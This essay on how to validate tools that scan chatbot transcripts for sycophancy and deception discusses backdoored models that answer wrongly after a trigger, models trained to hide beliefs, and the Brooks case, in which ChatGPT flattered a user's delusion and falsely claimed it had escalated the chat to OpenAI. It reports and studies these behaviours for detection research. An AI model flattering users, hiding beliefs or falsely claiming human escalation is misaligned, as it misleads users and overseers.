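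Liars' Bench already contains chats of this kind. *Telling FIBS* describes one of its settings, in which models answer true-or-false questions about a passage correctly unless the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. The passage is part of the prompt, so a scanner that reads the whole chat can check the answers against it. A scanner that reacted only to the model's style would flag correct answers too, and the tester would see this immediately.

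Cooney and colleagues provide a harder set. For the model that secretly assumes the user's gender, they wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions about traits such as age and hair colour. The model is lying when it says it has no information about the user's gender, but telling the truth when it says the same about hair colour. The two replies could be nearly identical, so a scanner that sees only the replies should do no better than chance. The maker of a deception detector could use this set to measure how many honest replies it wrongly flags.

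Test chats can also be artificial on the user's side. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do in their messages to chatbots, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A scanner that reads both sides of the chat might behave differently with real users, so it would be better to take the opening messages from real conversations.

None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench used a consumer scanner, and none of the six store pages compared earlier lists an error rate from a test like this. The models and chats are free to download, so the scanners' makers could run such a test without first collecting private conversations.

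### Are planted faults too artificial?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to catch than naturally faulty ones. Their narrow training targeted a single behaviour, and they cite research showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that emerged by accident during ordinary training might be spread more widely. This concern applies mainly to tools that read activations. For tools that scan chats, planted behaviour may be exaggerated, which would make the test chats easier to label than those real users would paste in.

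But some planted faults are hard to find. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given stronger secrecy training. On this harder group, no extra tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a naturally misaligned model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model. A toolmaker could give a very misleading impression by reporting results only for the easiest models.

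A more fundamental objection is that, like the model trained to give Alice wrong answers, a model with planted deception may not really be lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues are more optimistic about their own models because many confessed before the secrecy training, which suggests some awareness of the planted behaviour. But these models are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found reports unreliably on itself, so their confessions may be weak evidence.

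To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their private reasoning while denying it to the user. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, much better than their best activation probe (0.65). They caution that the comparison favours the judge because they selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie. Researchers can confirm a lie only if they can detect it somewhere, so no test set will include lies that leave no trace.

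The usual defence of planted faults is that a scanner's failure to detect them is still informative. If a scanner can't tell a model trained to flatter from the original, there is little reason to expect it to catch flattery that arose by accident and is probably subtler. This argument works well for faults that a reader can see. Cooney and colleagues accept that showing the behaviour may be enough when the goal is to catch harmful conduct rather than to establish a model's beliefs. The argument is much weaker for deception, because a model with a planted fault may not really be lying, and a scanner that doesn't flag it may have given the right answer.

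A scanner's failure to detect a visible fault isn't conclusive either. AuditBench's flattering model is supposed to flatter in a "sensible and appropriate way". A scanner built to catch gushing praise could miss this and still be useful against the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The failure would be useful evidence that the scanner misses polite flattery, but not that it misses everything. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it may show only that the planted fault was obvious.

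One result weakly suggests that success on planted faults can carry over to natural ones. In its tenth comparison, Bloom gave the unaltered Claude model high scores for self-promotion, although nobody had told the model to promote itself. The researchers agreed when they read the transcripts.

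## Scanning conversations that are known to have gone wrong

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT went wrong without anyone planting a fault in the chatbot. Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, Canada, spent about three weeks in May 2025 discussing what he came to believe was a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. ChatGPT encouraged him to think that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He had no history of mental illness. He eventually let go of these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to New York Times reporting that Nolan cites.

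Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts. This made a simple test possible, because a scanner for flattery or manipulation should give a conversation like this one a very bad score.

### What Adler found

Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had published for research, each a written question that a language model answers about a message. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming the user's uniqueness. At least three quarters of the messages must have received both flags, so the second figure adds less to the first than it might seem to.

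OpenAI had released the classifiers by April 2025, before the conversation took place, so nobody could have tuned them to fit it. The rates are also far too high to come from a few borderline messages.

Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, quotes Adler as arguing that if someone at OpenAI had been using these tools, "the concerning signs were there". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. But a flag would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Brooks told OpenAI's support staff that ChatGPT had had a severe psychological impact on him, and they replied with generic advice, such as how to change the name the chatbot called him.

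The two flags also don't cover one of the most disturbing parts of the transcript. When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and the session had already produced several critical flags. According to Landymore, ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or detect whether a conversation has been automatically flagged. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, which it hadn't.

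A scanner with only the transcript would have had no better grounds for doubt than Adler did. Its maker could still add a rule that highlights any claim by a chatbot that it has alerted a human. The highlight wouldn't show that the claim was false, but the user would know which claim to check with the company.

### How OpenAI built and checked the classifiers

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of classifiers, one with 25 questions and a later one with 53. Neither of Adler's flags appears in the first set, so both probably come from the second. The team's OpenAI members built the classifiers, while its MIT Media Lab members advised on a user survey and helped run a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days.

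The team wanted to know how often people turn to ChatGPT for emotional reasons, and whether heavy use goes along with loneliness or dependence. They used classifiers to study more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

Each classifier in the first set prompts a language model with a short stretch of conversation, with the last message marked, and one question about that message, such as whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The model outputs yes, no or unsure. The instructions also tell it to ignore fiction the user requested, which should prevent some of the false alarms that a phrase list would produce. The second set adds clarifying criteria and optional rewordings, so a researcher can ask the same question in several ways.

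The team checked each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. It does report indirect evidence that, among about 400 users who had answered the survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This is convergent validity again, and it mostly concerns what users feel, not whether the chatbot behaved badly.

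The trial is a better check. Some participants talked to a voice version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and others to one instructed to be formal and composed. The classifiers for the assistant's messages fired more often on the first version, as they should if they detect emotional behaviour. As in the Social Sycophancy Scale study, the instructions gave researchers a known difference to test against, but the comparison doesn't show how many individual messages the classifiers got wrong.

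Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and that their performance depends on the language model that runs them. They present the results as descriptive statistics rather than "a high-precision description of individual interactions", which is what someone who pastes in a single chat wants. These errors don't weaken Adler's result much, since occasional mistakes couldn't produce rates of 85% or 90%, but they matter for a chat in which a classifier fires three or four times.

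### Why long chats collect flags

For most of their analysis, Phang and colleagues flagged a whole conversation if a classifier fired on any message in it. A scanner might naturally use the same rule, but it works badly for long chats. Suppose a classifier wrongly fires on 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. A harmless chat with 10 chatbot messages then has about a 10% chance of being flagged, while one with 200 has an 87% chance. The rule would almost certainly flag a conversation as long as Brooks's, even if ChatGPT had behaved perfectly.

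The paper offers a correction. It estimates how likely a flag would be in a conversation of standard length, by imagining that someone draws K messages at random from the N that were checked, of which m triggered the classifier:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing K messages with no flags among them, and the score is the chance of drawing at least one flag. (For conversations shorter than K, the original yes-or-no rule applies.)

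If two of a chat's 100 checked messages triggered the classifier, the original rule gives the chat a score of 1, the worst possible, while the adjusted score with K = 10 is 0.19. If 85 had triggered it, the adjusted score would still be almost exactly 1. The correction therefore reduces the effect of stray flags but still gives a high score to a case as extreme as Brooks's. When the team applied it to the trial, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, though the overall pattern stayed similar. The paper's main results use the uncorrected scores because they are simpler to interpret.

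Adler's percentages avoid the problem because they give the share of messages flagged, which doesn't automatically rise with conversation length. Consumer tools should also report a share, or at least show how many messages they checked.

### How high would an ordinary chat score?

A rate of 85% is alarming only if ordinary chats score much lower. If the agreement classifier flagged 5% of ChatGPT's messages in a typical conversation, it would clearly distinguish Brooks's conversation from the rest. If it flagged 80%, because ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone that spring, the 85% would mostly reflect ChatGPT's general behavior. Neither Landymore nor Nolan gives a rate for ordinary chats or a cut-off that Adler had fixed in advance.

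Phang and colleagues come closest to supplying one. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of the first 25 classifiers, most users had few conversations that triggered them, in some cases less than 1%. A small number of users triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. This suggests that emotional exchanges are concentrated in a small group, but the figures aren't comparable with Adler's because they come from the first set of classifiers, count conversations instead of messages, and cover voice mode from late 2024 onwards. The team ran the second set only on chats from the trial and published those rates as charts.

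The choice of comparison chats can also change the result. On the live service, most of the classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones, but this doesn't show that voice makes ChatGPT more emotional. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers for the assistant's messages fired more often in text than in either kind of voice. Phang and colleagues think people looking for an emotional exchange tend to choose voice. Similarly, comparing Brooks's chats with requests for recipes would make almost any classifier seem accurate. The comparison should include long conversations about users' own ideas, including some ideas that turned out to be sound.

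Brooks's own earlier chats might provide a partial baseline. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI alleges that he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work, and that it was a useful tool for nearly two years. If those chats survive, someone with his permission could score them in the same way. A low rate in them and a sharp rise in May would be much stronger evidence than the May figure alone, because the user would be the same. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, because both ChatGPT and the subjects he discussed changed over those two years.

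It would also help to know when the flags began. A tool that flags 85% of messages over three weeks could be very useful if the rate was already high on the second day, but if it rose only in the third week, the warning would have come when the user already believed in the discovery. Adler knew the outcome before he ran the classifiers, whereas a user has to decide how to respond to a score while the conversation is still going on.

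Scanning the logs that Moore and colleagues collected could show whether Adler's result holds for more than one man. But the logs don't include healthy conversations, so they couldn't be used to measure the false positive rate either.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 offers another possible test. *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* quotes OpenAI's statement at the time that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". One user had shown that it would readily endorse the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." If a scanner detects sycophancy, it should give that version's replies a higher average score than replies from the versions before and after it.

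This has some advantages over the tests with planted faults. Nobody had set out to make the model flatter people, so the flattery was as strong, or as subtle, as it is in real use. The developer's admission also provides a label that is independent of the scanner. Ideally, a tester would send the same prompts to all three versions. Because the update was withdrawn, an outsider would probably have to rely on replies that people saved at the time, and look for cases where someone had asked another version the same question.

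However, the label applies to the version, not to each reply, so this test has the same limit as Bloom's. The update may also have changed the length or layout of replies, and a scanner could use those changes to tell the versions apart. A tester could check by having people rate a sample of replies without telling them which version produced each one.

The version after the rollback isn't a reliable standard of good behaviour either. Brooks's conversation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, a list of writing on chatbot behaviour, includes a 2025 essay by Adler. In its title, he asks whether ChatGPT is "Actually Fixed Now" and calls his test results "Extremely Weird". A scanner might therefore be right to give bad scores to some chats from after the rollback. The fairest prediction is that average scores should rise with the update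 and fall after the rollback.

The episode also shows why users' approval is a poor substitute for ground truth. OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, summarising the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but others at the company overruled them after experiments showed that users kept coming back. A scanner tuned to match which replies people like could give good scores to flattery. AI Trust Analysis, which takes its weights from a user survey, may run some risk of this, depending on what the survey asked.

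### Asking another chatbot

Brooks got an outside view from Gemini without using a scanner. Gemini may have been able to help because it hadn't spent three weeks building up the theory with him. A second chatbot can also assess whether the mathematics is right, which is more useful than what most scanners measure. A scanner for flattery, for example, would only count how often ChatGPT praised the theory.

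One success is very weak evidence of how often this works. Brooks's story became public partly because he stopped believing the first chatbot. Someone who asked a second chatbot and got another enthusiastic answer would have had less reason to doubt the first, and might never have contacted a journalist or a researcher.

The answer may depend on which chatbot the person asks. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by posing as an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. The chatbot that helped Brooks belongs to one of the families that did badly in this test. The two results are compatible, because the versions may have differed and talking with a deluded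 person over many messages is a different task from judging a claim he brings from elsewhere.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a more systematic kind of second opinion. After every user message and every reply, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the whole conversation so far and judges several times whether it has become parasocial, meaning that the user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. The paper concludes that language models seem able to detect such bonds, but calls the work a feasibility study. The method also looks for attachment rather than false beliefs, and a man who has fallen for a false theory may not be attached to the chatbot.

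Asking a second chatbot for its opinion is like using an LLM judge without written definitions of what to look for. Even judges with careful definitions often disagreed with human raters, so a casual "Is this chatbot manipulating me?" is unlikely to do better. The wording of the request could also matter a great deal. The second chatbot is probably more likely to flatter the user, as the first one did, if they write "I've made a breakthrough, can you confirm it?" than if they write "A stranger sent me this proof, find the mistake."

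To measure how accurate second opinions are, researchers could have people describe claims to a fresh chatbot in their own words, using a mix of sound and unsound claims that experts have already checked. They would need to count both the sound claims the chatbot dismissed and the unsound ones it endorsed, because a chatbot that dismissed every claim would also have rescued Brooks.

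## False alarms and false reassurance

How far a user should trust a flag depends on both how good the scanner is and how common bad conversations are. If bad conversations are rare enough, most flags from even a good scanner will be false alarms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates of how often their chatbots' conversations contain serious problems, so it's possible to work out roughly how likely a flag is to be correct.

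### How common bad conversations are

Anthropic's estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgements or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", where the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

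This figure measures a risk of harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, a figure that also includes chats where the risk was only moderate. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot.

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of chats on software development.

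OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe users' conditions and don't measure the chatbot's behaviour. For example, ChatGPT might respond well to a suicidal user but badly to a healthy user with an unrealistic business plan.

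The share of users who have had a bad chat can also differ from the share of chats that are bad. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 chats each in a week, and 20 of the 20,000 chats are bad, or 1 in 1,000. If every bad chat belongs to a different person, 2% of users have had one. If they all belong to the same person, only 0.1% have.

Both companies used automated classifiers to get these rates, and small errors matter a lot when counting rare events. In the Anthropic study, Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus chose the same severity level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this sample, so the check doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,100 conversations that Opus flagged for severe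 reality distortion potential were false alarms. If half were, the rate would be closer to 1 in 2,600. The rate could also be too low, since Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some scale.

A reasonable guess for severe cases is therefore about 1 in 1,000, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Mild flattery is presumably much more common.

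### What the same flag means to different users

Suppose a scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which is somewhat better than Gemini did on the random half of the messages that Moore and colleagues checked. Suppose also that someone runs it on 100,000 ordinary conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad.

| | Truly bad | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
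| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags, about 1.6%, are correct. OpenAI explains its own false positives the same way, comparing them to those from testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For half of the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.92%. This is possible. Anthropic's classifiers rated 0.076% of all conversations as severe for reality distortion potential, so their false alarm rate can't have been much higher than that, even if every one of those ratings was wrong. But a scanner that flags several chats a day for an ordinary user has a specificity far below 99.92%.

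A flag is more likely to be right when the user already has reason to worry. Suppose a woman's friends have told her that she has changed since she began consulting a chatbot about her job, and suppose one in five people with similar reasons for concern turn out to be right. Of 1,000 such people, 200 have a bad conversation. The scanner flags 160 of those conversations and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, so 80% of its flags are right. It clears the other 800 conversations, of which 40 are bad, so a clean result lowers her risk from 20% to 5%.

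Odds make the calculation easier to repeat for other users:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For this scanner, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. The woman starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends with 4 to 1. The ordinary user starts with odds of 1 to 999 and ends with 16 to 999, which is still only about a 1.6% chance. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

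The woman's 80% figure is probably too high. Harmless conversations that worry people probably look more like bad ones than a recipe request does, so the scanner will wrongly flag more of them. If its specificity fell to 80%, it would wrongly flag 160 of the 800 harmless conversations, and only half of its flags would be right.

The calculation also assumes that the flag gives her new information. If she became worried because the chatbot kept calling her plan brilliant, and the scanner works by counting words like "brilliant", the flag mostly repeats what she had already noticed. Her friends' concern adds more to a flag because it comes from how she has behaved outside the chat.

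The people in the worst conversations may not be worried at all. Sharma and colleagues found that, among chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief went on believing it. A website where people paste in chats will therefore mostly get worried users. Their worry makes its flags more informative, but the site will miss many of the people who most need a warning. An extension that checks every reply can reach them, but it will raise many more false alarms.

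### Errors add up over a long chat

A scanner that checks every message is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long chat than in a short one. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, a harmless chat with 100 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag. If the scanner checks each message for five different faults, with a 1% false alarm rate for each, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance to 5% when checking for a single fault, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1 message in 2,000.

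These errors probably aren't independent. If a chatbot opens every reply with the same cheerful phrase, a phrase list will flag that phrase every time or never. A scanner that mistakes fiction for a sincere conversation may keep doing so throughout the chat. An LLM judge that reads each message together with the three before it has four chances to misread the same line.

In the extreme case, the scanner would flag all 100 messages in one harmless chat out of every 100, and none in the other 99. Its error rate per message would still be 1%, but the chance of a harmless chat getting any false flags would be 1% instead of 63%. Real scanners presumably fall in between.

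When errors cluster like this, false alarms affect fewer chats but are much more convincing. A user who sees one flag in 100 messages may well ignore it, but a novelist whose scanner flags all 100 could reasonably conclude that something is badly wrong. Showing the share of messages flagged works well against stray errors but doesn't help with clustered ones.

Repeated checks can also produce false reassurance. Suppose an LLM judge flags a particular bad conversation in 80% of runs, with the misses falling more or less at random. A user who keeps scanning until the chat comes back clean, up to three times, has a 49% chance of getting a clean result and may be tempted to believe it.

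### What a clean result leaves out

The drop from 20% to 5% applies only if the scanner can detect the fault the user is worried about. Suppose the woman's 20% consists of a 10% chance that the chatbot is flattering her and a 10% chance that it has given her wrong facts about her pension. The scanner detects flattery with the same 80% sensitivity, but it flags chats with wrong facts no more often than harmless ones.

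Of 1,000 people in her position, the scanner would clear 20 of the 100 with a flattering chatbot, 95 of the 100 with wrong facts and 760 of the 800 with neither. After a clean result, the chance that her conversation was bad would therefore be 13%, not 5%. The chance that her pension facts are wrong would rise slightly, from 10% to 11%, because a clean result makes flattery less likely.

A scanner can't detect hidden loyalties, omissions or anything else that isn't visible in the text. A green light with no explanation can lead users to assume that it rules out all of these. "No excessive praise found in 60 replies; facts not checked" would be less satisfying, but it would show users what they still need to check.

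A good score for the chatbot also doesn't mean that the user is well. If a chatbot responds appropriately to a suicidal man, a scanner for chatbot misbehaviour should give the conversation a good score. A relative who takes that score to mean there is nothing to worry about could delay getting him help. This is a good reason for Is My AI Alive? to show crisis helplines with every result.

### Do people follow the verdict?

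The calculations above show how often a scanner would be wrong, but the harm also depends on what people do with its verdicts. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on lies told by people, in which participants who asked for an algorithm's verdict usually followed it.

In one study, 986 people described their plans for the next weekend, once truthfully and once falsely, and earned extra money if a later reader believed the lie. A language model trained to tell the two apart was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

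Another 2,040 people each read one statement and decided whether to accuse its writer of lying. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and they knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Access to the verdict | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 46% |
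| Always shown | 30% | 56% |
| Could ask, but never received it | 23% | 48% |
| Could buy it for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |

In the last group, 31% bought the verdict. Of the buyers who were told "lie", 85% accused the writer, and of those who were told "true", 94% did not. In the group where everyone saw the verdict without asking, only 40% of those told "lie" made the accusation. People who asked for a verdict but never received it accused 28% of writers, not significantly more than the 21% accused by people who didn't ask. Buyers therefore seem to have accused more readily mostly because they saw the verdict, not because they were more suspicious to begin with.

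People who paste a chat into a scanner have chosen to ask for a verdict, as the buyers in the experiment did, which is a reason to expect many of them to follow it. The buyers trusted the tool much more than was warranted. Half of the statements in the experiment were lies. If only a fifth had been, the tool's "lie" verdicts would have been right about 30% of the time.

The experiment also offers some evidence for imperfect tools. People who always saw the verdict judged more accurately than those who never did, although they would have done even better by copying it.

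Chatbot users might behave differently for several reasons. They may be more willing to accuse a chatbot because they can't hurt its reputation or cost it a bonus. But a user who has talked to the same chatbot for weeks may be more reluctant than a stranger reading about someone's weekend. Most scanners are also free, and Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free tool might attract more users who take its verdicts less seriously. Their tool gave a plain "true" or "false", which is easier to follow than a score of 72.

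### What people infer from a missing warning

When some items carry warnings, people may assume that the others are fine. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first study, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones.

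The effects on belief were small. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), people rated false headlines 0.220 on average when there were no warnings. In the group with warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 if they carried a warning and 0.229 if they didn't. Among those in that group who answered a question about what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

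A second study found larger effects. It asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and showed some of them a large red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

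The stamps still did more good than harm, since people in that group would have shared about 21% of all false headlines. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines had stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased how many people shared. The effects probably wouldn't stay the same, because a missing stamp means less when stamps are rare. Even so, a scanner that misses most bad replies could plausibly do more harm by leaving those replies unflagged than good by flagging the rest.

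Pennycook and colleagues point out that this inference can be rational. If fact-checkers look at some headlines and mostly get them right, a headline without a warning is a little more likely to be true, just as a clean scan lowers the woman's risk. People go wrong when they assume that someone has checked an item when nobody has. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, so that a missing stamp meant "not checked", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

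A scanner has no basis for labeling a reply "TRUE" if it hasn't checked the facts, but it could label replies "checked for flattery" or "not checked". It is unclear whether such labels would work as well for chatbot replies as for headlines, because headlines are short, separate claims, while a reply may mix good and bad advice in one paragraph.

The headline studies also found that people didn't reject warnings about things they wanted to believe. The "FALSE" stamp cut sharing from 33.7% to 16.7% for headlines that suited a person's politics, and from 26.0% to 14.7% for those that didn't. This is mildly encouraging, although someone who has spent three weeks on a theory with a chatbot has much more invested in it than a reader has in a headline.

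### Warnings on chatbots

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) was a more direct test, using a chatbot that really was sycophantic. The 2,610 participants talked with the chatbot about a real dilemma involving someone in their lives, and the chatbot took eight turns. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot as an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or warned about both its sycophancy and the possible effects.

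The plain AI label did not significantly change how people saw the chatbot. The two sycophancy warnings slightly reduced trust in it. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. People also said they were a little less likely to use the chatbot again. The warnings had limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice.

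This result is discouraging for scanners because the warnings were always true, and a scanner that is often wrong would have trouble doing better with a similar banner. Flagging a particular message might work better than a general warning, since it gives the user something specific to reconsider. The trial also couldn't measure the harm from false alarms, because every chatbot in it was sycophantic.

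The banner resembles an automatic scanner in that nobody had asked for it. In the lie detection experiment, von Schenk and colleagues estimated that people who wouldn't have requested a verdict completely ignored it when they saw one anyway. If chatbot users behave the same way, automatic scanners may reach people who aren't worried without changing what they do.

Researchers have also designed trials of flags on individual messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people recruited online talk to a manipulative chatbot with or without flags that they can open to read about the tactic and the chatbot's hidden incentives. The trial measures how people respond and how far their beliefs shift. A consumer scanner could name a tactic but would rarely have information about a hidden incentive, so these flags are more informative than those most users could expect.

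*AI Watchdog* (2026) compares having no warnings with four versions of a warning system, which differ in when the warnings appear and how users engage with them. Each participant sees 28 chatbot messages, including 10 scripted manipulative ones, and the researchers record whether people notice the manipulation and whether they go along with it. The trial is closer to real use than a banner is, but manipulation is far more common in it than in ordinary chats. At that rate, about 90% of the flags from the scanner in the earlier example would be right, so people would have good reason to trust it. They would soon stop trusting the same scanner if only 1.6% of its flags were right, so any benefit in a trial like this is likely to be larger than in daily use.

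### Is an imperfect flag worth having?

A false alarm does little harm if the user only spends ten minutes checking it. For the 100,000 ordinary conversations, ten minutes on each of the 5,075 flags comes to about 846 hours, or 10.6 hours for each bad conversation found. That would be well worth it to catch a conversation like Brooks's early, but not to catch a bit of flattery. For the worried users, checking takes 12.5 minutes per bad conversation found. Most ordinary users would probably stop checking long before they reached a correct flag.

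Some people would lose more than ten minutes. Sharma and colleagues describe users who keep asking a chatbot the same anxious question, even after promising to stop. Someone with this habit might also start scanning every chat, and a scanner with 95% specificity would give them a false alarm in about one of every 20 harmless chats.

False alarms can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain spreading down his left arm, and it replies, "Call an ambulance now. Don't wait to see if it passes." A scanner that treats urgency as a sign of manipulation could flag this. If he waits because of the flag, that one false alarm could do more harm than many correct warnings about flattery prevent.

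The scanner also clears 20 of every 100 bad conversations. A user who was about to ask a friend for advice may then decide there's no need and carry on for another two weeks. This harm is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. The buyers in the lie detection experiment accepted a "true" verdict at least as readily as a "lie" verdict, so there's no reason to think people are more careful with good news.

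The best argument for an imperfect flag is that it might get people to think more carefully about a chatbot's answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users have tested ChatGPT for sycophancy. Some gave it a deliberately flawed argument to see whether it would agree, and others compared its answers with another chatbot's or looked for inconsistencies. If a false alarm leads a user to try one of these checks, they may learn something that the saved transcript couldn't show.

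Thinking harder doesn't always help, however. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes evidence from earlier research that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. It adds that measures designed to slow users down can change how much they rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A user who becomes equally suspicious of everything the chatbot writes will reject some good advice as well as some bad.

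If a scanner helps by making people pause to think, its score matters less. A reminder to pause, with no assessment of the conversation, might work just as well and couldn't cause false alarms or false reassurance. ChatGPT already shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. To justify a scanner on these grounds, its maker would have to show that its flags help people more than the same number of reminders shown at random.

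## What a convincing validation study would contain

Detectors of AI-written text are a useful precedent for transcript scanners because they are also consumer products that read a passage and return a verdict, and outsiders have tested several of them. One missed nearly half of the AI-written text of the kind its customers might submit, and another made almost no mistakes. Both makers had claimed high accuracy, so users could have learned which detector was more accurate only from the test results.

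### Two detectors of AI-written text

Workado, a company in Arizona, advertised that its AI Content Detector could distinguish human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged this claim in a *Complaint* issued in August 2025. According to the complaint, Workado hadn't built the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had posted it online for anyone to use. Workado told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. It never tested the detector on marketing copy, which is what its customers mostly submitted, and took its accuracy figure from results on academic text.

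The students had also tested other kinds of text and published the results, which were much worse. On non-academic writing, the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. This figure is the detector's sensitivity, though an FTC press release called it accuracy. The best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is fair if a customer only wants to know whether the tool will catch AI-written copy, but a coin would also flag half of all human writing.

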